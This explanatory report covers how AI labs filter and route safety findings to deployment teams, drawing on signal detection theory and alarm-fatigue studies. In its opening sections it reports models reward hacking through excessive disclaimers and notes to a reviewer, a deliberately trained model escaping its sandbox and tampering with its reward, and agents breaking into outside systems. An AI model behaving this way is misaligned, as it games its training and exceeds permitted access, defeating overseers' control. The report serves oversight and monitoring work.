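# How AI labs filter safety findings and route them to deployment teams

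## What safety findings are and which teams must act on them

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test the models before release and monitor them afterwards. A safety finding is an observation from this work suggesting that a system could cause harm or that a safeguard is not working. It may be a test score, an automated alert or an employee's doubt. A finding usually changes nothing unless it reaches a deployment team, the people who run a model for customers or inside the company (including for training and testing) and can change, restrict or stop it. Labs produce far more findings than these teams can read, so the labs filter the findings first.

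### From noticing to acting

In February 2026, Anthropic was training its model Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring rule rewards its successes. Staff noticed that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a habit it had picked up from training tasks that did. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company took both behaviours as signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task. It discarded three days of training, resumed from a copy saved before the behaviours began, and changed the tasks that had taught them.

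Later evidence supports the decision, even though stray notes in code comments harm nobody and three days of training is a real loss. Anthropic deliberately trained another model on 80 real training environments that it knew could be cheated (an environment is a task together with the software around it and the rule that scores it). In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox, the sealed space it was supposed to work in, and would tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment used a far higher proportion of flawed environments than an ordinary training run would, so it shows what reward hacking can lead to but is weak evidence of how likely that outcome was in February.

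The path from the odd comments to the discarded training has up to seven stages. First, a person or an automated monitor detects the problem. Triage then sorts findings by urgency and seriousness before anyone acts on them. Next, someone summarises the evidence for the decision-makers, who have not read the transcripts. Routing means choosing which person or team receives the finding, and escalation means passing it to someone with more authority, usually under a time limit. The receiver acts, and somebody later checks that the action worked. Anthropic describes what its staff saw in February and what the company did about it, but does not say which team spotted the comments, who agreed to lose three days of work, or how much time passed between the discovery and that decision.

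The first response to a safety finding can come before any person has judged it. After security incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to catch models trying to escape a test environment. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

### Where findings come from

Six sources supply most findings. The table gives a rough profile of each, and individual findings can depart from it a long way.

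| Source | Volume | Certainty of one finding | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release evaluations | Low: a batch of results per model version | Moderate, since tests measure stand-ins for the real danger | Depends on the date of launch or of first internal use |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system as an adversary would) | Low to moderate | High that a weakness exists, low on how often it will matter | High if the model is already live |
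| Monitors on live and internal use | Very high | Low | Minutes to days |
| User and outside reports | Uneven | Anything from a vague complaint to full proof | Often high, since harm may have happened already |
| Alignment research (how models come to pursue unintended goals) | Low | High for the experiment, lower for any given product | Usually low, but one result may bear on many models |
| Staff concerns | Very low | Hard to score | Unknown until someone looks |

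Evaluations are the oldest and most orderly of these. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices for that year's AI Safety Summit, already listed tests during training, after training and at intervals after release, along with processes for responding to the results. Evaluation scores can mislead in either direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because better tools or prompting may draw out more, and warns that a high score on a proxy test does not prove that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Whoever passes on a score therefore has to explain this uncertainty too.

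Monitoring of live use produces most safety findings. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The January edition reported 1.45 million for the previous half-year. Bans are only a loose guide to the number of findings, because one ban may rest on several alerts, many alerts lead to no ban, and some bans may concern breaches that have little to do with dangerous behaviour, such as use from an unsupported region. No team could read cases one by one at that rate. An October 2024 plan, kept in Anthropic's policy log (Anthropic, 2026), describes a sequence of filters in which a small, cheap model scans content and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. Edge cases that need judgement go to human reviewers.

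Labs monitored internal use less thoroughly. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews only afterward and on a sample of transcripts. OpenAI describes a similar gap in its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly where staff used models for coding, and less in research workloads. A low number of alerts from these areas may mean only that few monitors were running there.

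Outside reports can fill these gaps. OpenAI lists support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press among the ways it learns of possible incidents. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* include a disclosure form for security flaws, a contact address for users' safety reports, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Findings can also come to light through other labs and public bodies. OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another such case from its own testing.

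Alignment research findings and staff concerns are few but hard to handle. The experiment with 80 flawed environments showed what a class of defect can do to a model, but a result like that has no obvious owner because it concerns every team that builds environments. An employee's concern may have no score attached, yet it may be the only warning of a behaviour that nobody has built a monitor for yet.

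### Who receives them and what they can do

Product and launch teams control a model's product features, its standing instructions (the system prompt), who may use it and when it ships. By changing these, they can lower a risk in days without retraining the model. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure outside its task to less than 1% of the baseline. The model still has the tendency, though, and may show it again when run without those settings.

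On-call responders handle alerts at any hour. At OpenAI, staff paged for a severe alert can end the experiment involved, but this authority does not include deciding whether a model is fit for release.

Safeguards teams handle misuse. OpenAI (2025) describes platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor models in production, take enforcement action and report what they learn to the safety teams working on earlier stages. They both receive and supply findings. They can ban an account within minutes, but other teams must fix flaws that the model acquired in training.

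Those others include the owners of training and evaluation infrastructure, who can repair an environment, withdraw it, seal a sandbox or roll back a run. Anthropic used these powers in April 2026, when it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its monitoring teams rebuilt the review process while the owners tested and fixed their environments. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults from reward hacking to broken tasks. The checking stage was a new certification that each environment had to pass, once fixed, before it could enter another training run.

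Safety committees and leadership get involved when a decision affects a whole model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, gives oversight to a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, and leadership decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

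A single finding may need to go to several of these teams. The February case required one decision about the training run and another about the environments where the model had learned the behavior. If the finding had gone only to the people in charge of the run, they could have restored the earlier copy of the model, only for it to learn the same behavior again from the unchanged environments.

### False alarms and misses

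A false alarm is a finding that someone passes on but that needs no action. A miss is a finding that needed action but did not get it, because the filter held it back or the receiver did nothing. Most filters pass on a finding only if its evidence or seriousness is above a threshold. Harmless and serious cases overlap, so lowering the threshold lets more of both through.

Limited reading time makes the problem worse. Suppose that a monitor examines 1,000 cases a week, of which 20 are serious, and that reviewers have time to read 100. With a strict threshold, the monitor passes on 60 cases, 12 of them serious. The reviewers read all 60, so there are 48 false alarms and 8 missed serious cases. With a looser threshold, the monitor passes on 200 cases, 18 of them serious. Recall, the share of serious cases that the monitor passes on, rises from 60% to 90%, while precision, the share of passed-on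 cases that are serious, falls from 20% to 9%. But the reviewers can read only half of the 200 cases. If they cannot tell in advance which ones matter, they will reach about 9 of the 18 serious ones. Including the 2 that the monitor did not pass on, they will miss about 11 serious cases, compared with 8 under the strict threshold.

The trade-off holds only while the filter and the readers' time stay the same. A more accurate monitor or extra reviewers can reduce both errors. But in the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and faults began to outpace the company's ability to filter or fix them.

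Anthropic also found some cases where its monitors had correctly flagged an environment but a human reviewer had dismissed the flag as a false positive, so the flawed environment stayed in training longer than it should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Stricter criteria alone would delay more sound environments and take more of the reviewers' time, which is presumably why Anthropic is also working with environment owners to make the flags more precise.

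### What labs publish about internal circulation

OpenAI and Anthropic publish what they test for, who makes the final decision and sometimes what went wrong, but they publish much less about which team receives each finding and how soon.

OpenAI (2026) presents its *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May, as an account of how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, staff follow an internal incident response plan when judging the severity of a possible incident and "notifying appropriate internal teams". The passage on detection and triage does not name those teams or give severity levels or deadlines. OpenAI disclosed more in a report after the July incident, including a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing worrying activity. It described its severity-based triggers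 for escalation as still in development and promised to specify which teams must join a response. In August, OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic is more specific about who receives a different kind of document, its Risk Report. Every three to six months, it publishes this long assessment of the dangers its models pose and the protections in place. It commits to sharing the final, unredacted text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all regular-clearance staff. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance, also receive the report. Sharing it this widely lets many people object to its conclusions, but doesn't help with alerts that need a response the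 same day.

Anthropic has a published channel for employees to report, anonymously if they wish, that the company may be breaking its scaling policy. They can choose among recipients, and the board receives quarterly updates. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, points out that the channel's scope is narrow and that other kinds of misconduct fall under policies Anthropic had not made public when the group wrote. An engineer who only thinks that a model is behaving strangely has no breach to report and would need another route.

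Outside guidance does not recommend much more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, offers a template for AI developers called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It calls for them to clearly assign responsibility for risks and to set incident-reporting deadlines based on severity. A lab could publish both and still keep its routing rules private.

Most of what outsiders know about routing in practice therefore comes from companies' accounts of themselves, generally written after something has gone wrong. Anthropic described the February rollback in a post about the changes it had made since its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it had good reason to include a success. Such accounts also lack the numbers needed to judge how well a filter works. Anthropic gives the share of environments it flagged during the April freeze, but not the number of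 correct flags its reviewers had dismissed, so outsiders cannot work out how often it ignored valid warnings.

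## How many findings to pass on

A lab that knew how often its reviewers dismissed valid warnings would still have to decide how many findings to send them. Signal detection theory deals with this kind of decision. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and researchers later applied it to yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence in psychology, medicine and security screening.

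### Why every threshold makes errors

*The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) begins with an observer who watches a voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal with noise added. Noise can look like a signal or hide one, so the observer will sometimes be wrong under any rule. An automated monitor that reads an AI model's runs (a run is one task from start to finish) has the same difficulty, because some harmless runs look suspicious and some dangerous ones look routine.

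Glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye, illustrates the overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a simplified example in which normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either group. A doctor who treats everyone at 30 or above will treat some healthy people and leave some sick people untreated.

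The same paper illustrates the tradeoff between misses and false alarms with hypothetical numbers for breast screening. Suppose a clinic calls a woman back when her estimated probability of cancer is above 5%. It detects 80 of every 100 cancers and calls back 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 2%, it detects 95 of every 100 cancers and calls back 50 of every 100 healthy women, with X-rays of the same quality.

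The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a graph that shows every such trade-off at once. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the filter flags. Changing the threshold moves the filter along its curve, while better evidence lifts the whole curve. The area under the curve measures accuracy as the chance that the filter scores a random serious case higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect filter has an area of 1. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment in which general radiologists reading mammograms scored 0.81 on this measure, and 0.87 with the help of a statistical tool.

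Better tools reduce the overlap but do not remove it, so somebody still has to choose a threshold. Scurich (2022), in a report on screening air passengers and compiling watch lists, assumes that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on any predictive index, however accurate the algorithm.

### When a finding is worth a reader's time

In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, Tanner (1961) gives a short proof, which he credits to Fox, of the best place to draw the line between "yes" and "no". Suppose that an observer wants to maximize the detection rate minus W times the false-alarm rate, where W is a weight for how much false alarms matter. Each kind of evidence that leads to a "yes" adds its probability when a signal is present and subtracts W times its probability when there is only noise. The total is highest when the observer says "yes" to every kind of evidence that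 makes a positive contribution and to nothing else. A contribution is positive when the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, is greater than W.

For safety findings, the rule is easier to use in another form. Let p be the probability that a finding is serious, B the harm that acting on it would avert, and c the cost of the reader's attention. Passing the finding on brings an expected benefit of p × B. It costs c whether or not the finding turns out to be serious. Holding it back brings nothing and costs nothing. The filter should therefore pass the finding on when

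p × B > c, or equivalently p > c / B.

B is the harm that someone can still prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. Even a report of a severe flaw has a B close to zero if it arrives after the damage is done or goes to a team that cannot change anything.

Suppose that reading a flag takes $50 of an analyst's time and that acting on a serious run averts $100,000 of harm. A flag is then worth reading if the run has more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being serious. The same calculation can be reversed to infer the values behind an existing threshold. A clinic that calls women back when their chance of cancer is at least 5% is acting as if finding a cancer were worth 20 times the cost of a follow-up examination, or 50 times if the threshold is 2%.

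Medical researchers use a closely related rule, decision curve analysis, to judge whether a predictive model is useful. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts postpartum depression, gives the formula. The net benefit is the number of true positives minus a fraction of the number of false positives, all divided by the number of patients. The fraction is P / (1 − P), where P is the threshold probability, so at a threshold of 20% each false positive cancels a quarter of a true positive.

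Under this measure, acting on every case can be worse than acting on none. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* concerns a complication that can follow the repair of a weakened artery. At the 20% threshold, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in one test group and 5.9 in another. Treating nobody scores zero by definition, and treating everybody scored −4.0. Each patient treated unnecessarily counts as minus a quarter at this threshold, so the −4.0 implies that about 17 patients in 100 had the complication. Forwarding every finding is equivalent to treating everybody, and serious findings are probably much rarer than 17 in 100.

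### Rare failures and mostly false lists

The rarer a condition is, the lower p is before anyone looks at the evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick, because false positives among the many healthy people outnumber the true positives. People who judge such results by intuition tend to overlook the base rate, which is how common the disease is in the population.

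Axelsson then applied the arithmetic to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, and a single security officer who also has other duties. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% are genuine. But if it catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

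The base rate also fixes the value of W in Tanner's rule. If r is the base rate, the condition p × B > c is the same as requiring a likelihood ratio greater than

((1 − r) / r) × (c / (B − c)).

The first part is the number of harmless cases for each serious one. The second compares the cost of a false alarm with the net gain from a correct one. The formula is a simple case of a general one that Swets and colleagues take from the 1954 paper. If 1 run in 10,000 is serious and the costs are $50 and $100,000 as before, W is about 5, so a run is worth reading if its evidence is at least five times as likely in a serious run as in a harmless one.

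To set a threshold, a lab therefore needs to estimate how often a failure happens as well as how bad a miss would be, even for failures it greatly fears. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make this point in a debate among philosophers of science over whether social and moral values should affect how much evidence scientists demand. They use signal detection theory to argue that nobody can settle the question without base rates.

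### What happens when readers run out of time

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." In passages reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon adds that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He invited friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

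Simon also argued that a new information system or department reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more of what they used to read than it produces. Many monitors in AI labs would fail this test. A monitor that replaces manual reading saves time, but one that covers runs nobody used to read can only add to somebody's work. Such a monitor may still be worth having, as long as the lab accounts for the time people spend reading its output.

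A hypothetical lab's models complete 100,000 runs a week, 10 of which contain a serious problem. Its reviewers can read 160 flags a week, and they read them in random order. The lab can set its monitor's threshold loose or strict.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Serious runs flagged | 9 | 6 |
| All runs flagged | about 1,009 | about 106 |
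| Precision | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Serious runs that the team reads | about 1.4 | 6 |

As in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the team catches fewer serious runs with the looser threshold. It reads only 16% of the flags, so it reaches about 16% of the nine serious ones, or 1.4 on average. This happens even with a good monitor. If its scores follow bell-shaped distributions, a monitor with these error rates would pick the serious run out of a random pair more than 99% of the time, far more often than the radiologists picked the right mammogram. But more than 99% of its flags under the loose threshold are still false alarms. Even 1.4 may be too high, because it ignores alert fatigue, the tendency of people to respond less as alerts become more numerous or more often false.

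The rule p × B > c gives the right answer here only if c includes the value of what the reader would otherwise have read. The loose threshold adds 903 flags to the strict list, and 3 of them are serious. With B at $100,000, each extra flag is worth about $330 on average. While the team has time to spare, reading one costs $50, so it is worth passing on. Once the week is full, reading an extra flag means skipping another. A flag from the strict list has a 5.7% chance of being serious, so it is worth about $5,700. If an extra flag displaces one of these, the cost of reading the extra flag rises from $50 to more than $5,700, and it is no longer worth passing on.

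This displacement causes the whole loss. If the team reads the flags in random order, the 903 extra flags take up about 143 of the 160 places and yield, on average, about half a serious run. The team then has time for only 17 of the 106 flags on the strict list, so it misses about five serious runs that it would otherwise have read.

The lab could also hire more readers. Reading all 1,009 flags instead of 160 would cost about $42,000 more a week, and each serious run the team reads saves $100,000. At these values the lab should hire, although it would need a team more than six times as large as the current one. Until it has that team, c stays high and the threshold should stay strict.

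A threshold that suits the monitor alone may therefore be wrong for the monitor and its readers together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached this conclusion about factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. They modelled an automatic alarm and its human operator as a single detection system in which each receives noisy, partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually set the alarm for its own best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this did not give the best overall performance, and that adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload could bring large gains.

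### Reading the most suspicious cases first

In the example, the loose list does worse mainly because the team reads it in random order. Suppose the monitor gives every run a suspicion score and both thresholds are cut-offs on this score. The 106 flags on the strict list are then the 106 highest-scoring flags on the loose list. If the team sorts the loose list by score and reads the top 160, it reads the entire strict list and 54 more flags, so it catches the same 6 serious runs and perhaps another.

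Reading the flags in order of score finds only slightly more serious runs than using the strict threshold. If the score does not separate serious from harmless runs among the 903 extra flags, the 54 additional readings find 0.2 serious runs on average, for a total of 6.2. If the scores follow bell-shaped distributions that match the error rates at both thresholds, the total is about 6.7. Reading the same list in random order finds only 1.4 serious runs, so ordering it by score is a much larger improvement there, and it requires no change to the monitor or the team.

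Sorting by score is right only when every finding involves the same possible harm and takes equally long to read. Otherwise the team should sort by p × B per hour of reading. A flag with a 10% chance of revealing a $100,000 problem is worth $10,000 an hour if it takes an hour to check. A flag with a 2% chance of revealing an equally costly problem is worth $24,000 an hour if it takes five minutes to check, so it should come first. Teams that always start with the highest score will leave many quick checks undone.

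A cut-off still has uses. In a quiet week the top 160 may include flags that are not worth $50 of anybody's time, and an urgent alert cannot wait for a weekly ranking. Managers can also measure how short of readers they are by counting the unread flags above the cut-off.

Showing reviewers how suspicious each flag is may help them divide their time. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers that sometimes contained a signal. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. These graded alerts could improve how people divided their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to their workload. The result supports putting scores on flags, but it doesn't show how much reviewers would gain, because reading a long transcript is much more complex than watching four numbers.

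### New failures, unreliable probabilities and weak clues

In the standard theory, each case is either signal or noise. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) addresses the problem that real situations often fall between the two. Safety findings do, since their harms range from a model ignoring a minor instruction to a model attacking a hospital. The rule can allow for this if somebody supplies a value for each possible level of harm and the filter adds up p × B over those levels. A finding with a 2% chance of a $100,000 problem and a 30% chance of a $1,000 one has an expected value of $2,300.

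Nobody can estimate p and B for a new kind of failure. A filter that ranked findings by direct harm would have put Claude Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer" near the bottom, although they were valuable for what they revealed about the training tasks. The first example of a new failure can change the estimates of p and B for all the later ones, so B should include what the lab could learn, which is even harder to estimate.

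A rough estimate of B may be enough while readers have time. If a flag costs $50 to read and has a 1% chance of being serious, it is worth passing on as long as B is above $5,000, and people can often tell whether a problem is above or below such a threshold. This no longer works when readers are at capacity, because a strange finding then competes with familiar ones whose harm is easier to argue for. A lab could set aside some reading time for unusual findings. In the invented example, the strict list leaves 54 places free each week. If the team gave them all to unusual cases instead of reading further down the ranking, it would find between 0.2 and 0.7 fewer serious runs of known kinds a week. That seems worthwhile for some chance of noticing a failure that nobody has thought to look for.

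Such a failure may also receive a low p, because reviewers looking for a new kind of misbehaviour have no example to compare it with. Axelsson distinguishes detectors that search for the signatures of known attacks, which have difficulty with new ones, from detectors that flag anything unusual. People also do better when they know what to look for. Tanner's listeners tried to hear a faint tone in noise, and their results resembled those of an observer with a poor memory of the tone. When the experimenters played a reference tone with the same pitch and timing in every trial, that pattern disappeared, leaving only an effect like that of extra noise.

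Even for familiar failures, a monitor's score may not be a true probability. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the findings scored at 10% turn out to be serious. A monitor can put cases in the right order and still be badly calibrated. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of models that predict risk in heart surgery, points out that such models generally bring less benefit than their ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients would suggest. Only the order matters when ranking a single monitor's flags, but labs run several monitors, and a shared queue mixes their scales. If one monitor gives 30% to cases that are serious 3% of the time, its flags will rank above a well-calibrated monitor's 10% flags, which are more likely to be serious.

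Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Swets and colleagues warn that a statistical rule loses accuracy on cases that differ substantially from those used to build it. A new model may differ that much from the older models whose behaviour was used to build the monitor.

Researchers disagree about whether people should correct the scores by hand. Swets and colleagues retell an old story in favour of correcting them, in which a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema tomorrow, but his psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg. An engineer may likewise know something decisive about a flagged run that the monitor could not include in its score. But the developers of a well-known tool for predicting violence, who once thought that clinicians' adjustments might improve its estimates, later decided that the adjustments made the estimates worse. A sensible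 compromise would let reviewers override a score only when they can name the fact missing from it.

The rule also misses findings that matter only in combination, and scoring single findings better would not fix this. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is serious and that each of three independent clues is ten times as common in serious runs as in harmless ones. A run with one of these clues has a 0.1% chance of being serious. For a run with all three, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1,000 and the chance rises to about 9%, which is higher than the average on the strict list. A filter that judges each clue separately, with a threshold of 1%, would discard all three.

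The multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent. Swets and colleagues note that counting the same information twice distorts the estimate. If three monitors all flag a transcript because of the same odd sentence, their alerts provide little more evidence than a single alert would.

A lab can also wait for more evidence before deciding whether to pass on a finding. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall let people choose how many observations to make before answering and asked them to balance accuracy against time. People seemed able to combine the evidence from successive observations optimally, although some common training methods led them to combine it less efficiently. A lab could do something similar with findings below its threshold by keeping them, grouping them by model and by training environment, and applying the threshold to each group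 as well as to each finding. However, B shrinks during the wait if the model keeps running.

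## What overload does to the people who receive reports

Evidence from alarms in hospitals and industrial control rooms suggests that a reader gives the hundredth flag of the week less care than the first. The calculations so far have assumed equal care. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts in their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were justified, because the clinician knew something about the patient that was missing from the electronic record. But researchers have also linked overrides to medication errors and serious harm, including deaths.

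### Too much work or too little trust

People use the term "alert fatigue" for two problems. One is overload, in which a person gets more alerts than they have time or attention for, so they rush through some and never look at others. The other is learned distrust, in which a person stops taking a source's alerts seriously, even when they have time to check them, because so many have been false or repetitive.

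If overload is the cause, responses should get worse as the number of alerts per person rises, even when every alert is genuine, and should recover soon after the number falls. In a busy week, responses to a reliable monitor should worsen about as much as responses to a poor one. If distrust is the cause, responses should depend on each monitor's record. Reviewers would ignore a monitor that is usually wrong, even when they have few alerts to review, and would keep responding to one that is usually right. Distrust should also last longer, because reviewers have to see a monitor get several cases right before they trust it again, and they won't see that if they have stopped opening its alerts.

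A lab can reduce overload by hiring more reviewers, sending each of them fewer alerts or giving them more time. These measures do little to reduce distrust, because new reviewers would receive the same false alerts and learn to distrust them too. The remedy for distrust is to correct the faulty rule, remove duplicates and then tell reviewers what has changed.

Distrust can lead a team to leave reports unread even when it has time to read them. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as it turns out to be right. Suppose a reviewer receives 100 flags, 6 of them serious, and has time to read them all. If she investigates only 6 and cannot tell in advance which ones matter, she will find 0.4 serious cases on average, instead of the 6 she would find by reading every flag.

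The two problems are hard to separate in practice because a loose threshold both lengthens the list and makes more of it false, as it did for the team with 1,009 flags. One problem can also hide the other. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a recent qualitative study, some participants described less fatigue from alerts of little use. One explained that staff did not rely on the alerts in their record system, so they did not tire of them. A survey of alert fatigue may therefore miss the people who ignore alerts most.

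### Doctors and repeated reminders

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two explanations using real medical records, but they divided them differently than this report does. They counted false and repetitive alerts as part of overload, because sorting them takes effort, and used "desensitization" for the way people may get used to an alert over time. Their result on repeated alerts is therefore relevant to both overload and distrust as defined here.

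The records came from 112 primary-care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders. Judging by the acceptance figures, fewer than 1% of the drug warnings affected what the clinician ordered.

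Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit had a 30% lower acceptance rate, for example 14% instead of 20%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the proportion of repeats, meaning the same reminder sent to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw in a year nor the number of visits made a detectable difference.

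The 30% figure compares clinicians by their averages, so it does not show that a fourth reminder during a visit makes a doctor ignore the first three. The researchers also did not assign reminders at random, and clinicians who get more of them may have more complicated patients. The researchers adjusted for the number of illnesses but had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

The result for patient numbers is weak evidence against the simplest overload explanation, that people ignore alerts because they have too much work of any kind. It is weak because a clinician who works more days sees more patients a year without being busier on any of those days. The result for repeated alerts is consistent with distrust, but it could also reflect workload, since repeats take time to dismiss. The researchers used repetition as a stand-in for a lack of useful information because they could not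 check more than a million alerts by hand.

Clinicians who overrode the first copy of an alert were more likely to override later copies. For reminders, they overrode 87.9% of later copies if they had overridden the first, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. Some of this may be habit and some may be good judgement, since a doctor with a sound reason to override a warning probably still has that reason when the warning reappears. Either way, repeating a drug warning after an override achieved almost nothing.

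Ancker and colleagues found little sign that people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly launched reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already getting thousands a year, so they may have been weary of reminders before these six arrived. An earlier study cited in the paper found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

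Two other studies cited in the paper give stronger evidence of overload. In a trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, each additional message per week was associated with a 41% drop in the odds of a recipient remembering what a message said. For someone with a 50% chance of remembering, that would mean a drop to about 37%. The messages were notices, not alarms that could prove false, so distrust is a less plausible explanation. In the other study, experts reviewed medical charts to find which alert overrides had been mistakes. The only factor associated with the mistakes was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. Mistaken overrides are a more relevant measure of safety than an acceptance rate, which counts sensible and dangerous overrides alike.

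### Alarm floods in control rooms

In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The plant had been unstable for hours after an electrical storm. According to the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator that investigated, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. They could not have worked through them all, even if they had trusted every one.

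Distrust played a larger part at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, where explosions in September 1998 killed two people and cut Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms, according to *Alarm handling*, a briefing from HPOG, a group that works on human error in the oil and gas industry. The plant produced 300 to 400 alarms on an ordinary day, about one every four minutes, and 8,500 during one incident, at 12 a minute.

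A single fault can set off dozens of alarms that are all true, so more accurate alarms would not necessarily prevent an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, lists this among the common faults of alarm systems: the cause of a problem and its effects each raise an alarm, all with similar priority. Similarly, one defective training environment can cause AI monitors to flag every run that uses it. Grouping those flags by environment would present them to the reviewer as one problem.

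Industry bodies later set limits on how many alarms an operator should face. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The engineering company ABB dates their first publication to 1999 and 2009. The guide is now in its fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre combines limits from these documents and a related international standard, IEC 62682:

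| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long period, such as 24 hours | Under 5 | More than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. The limit on the average alarm rate comes from an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond before taking on another. At that pace, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken two operators about 23 hours to handle.

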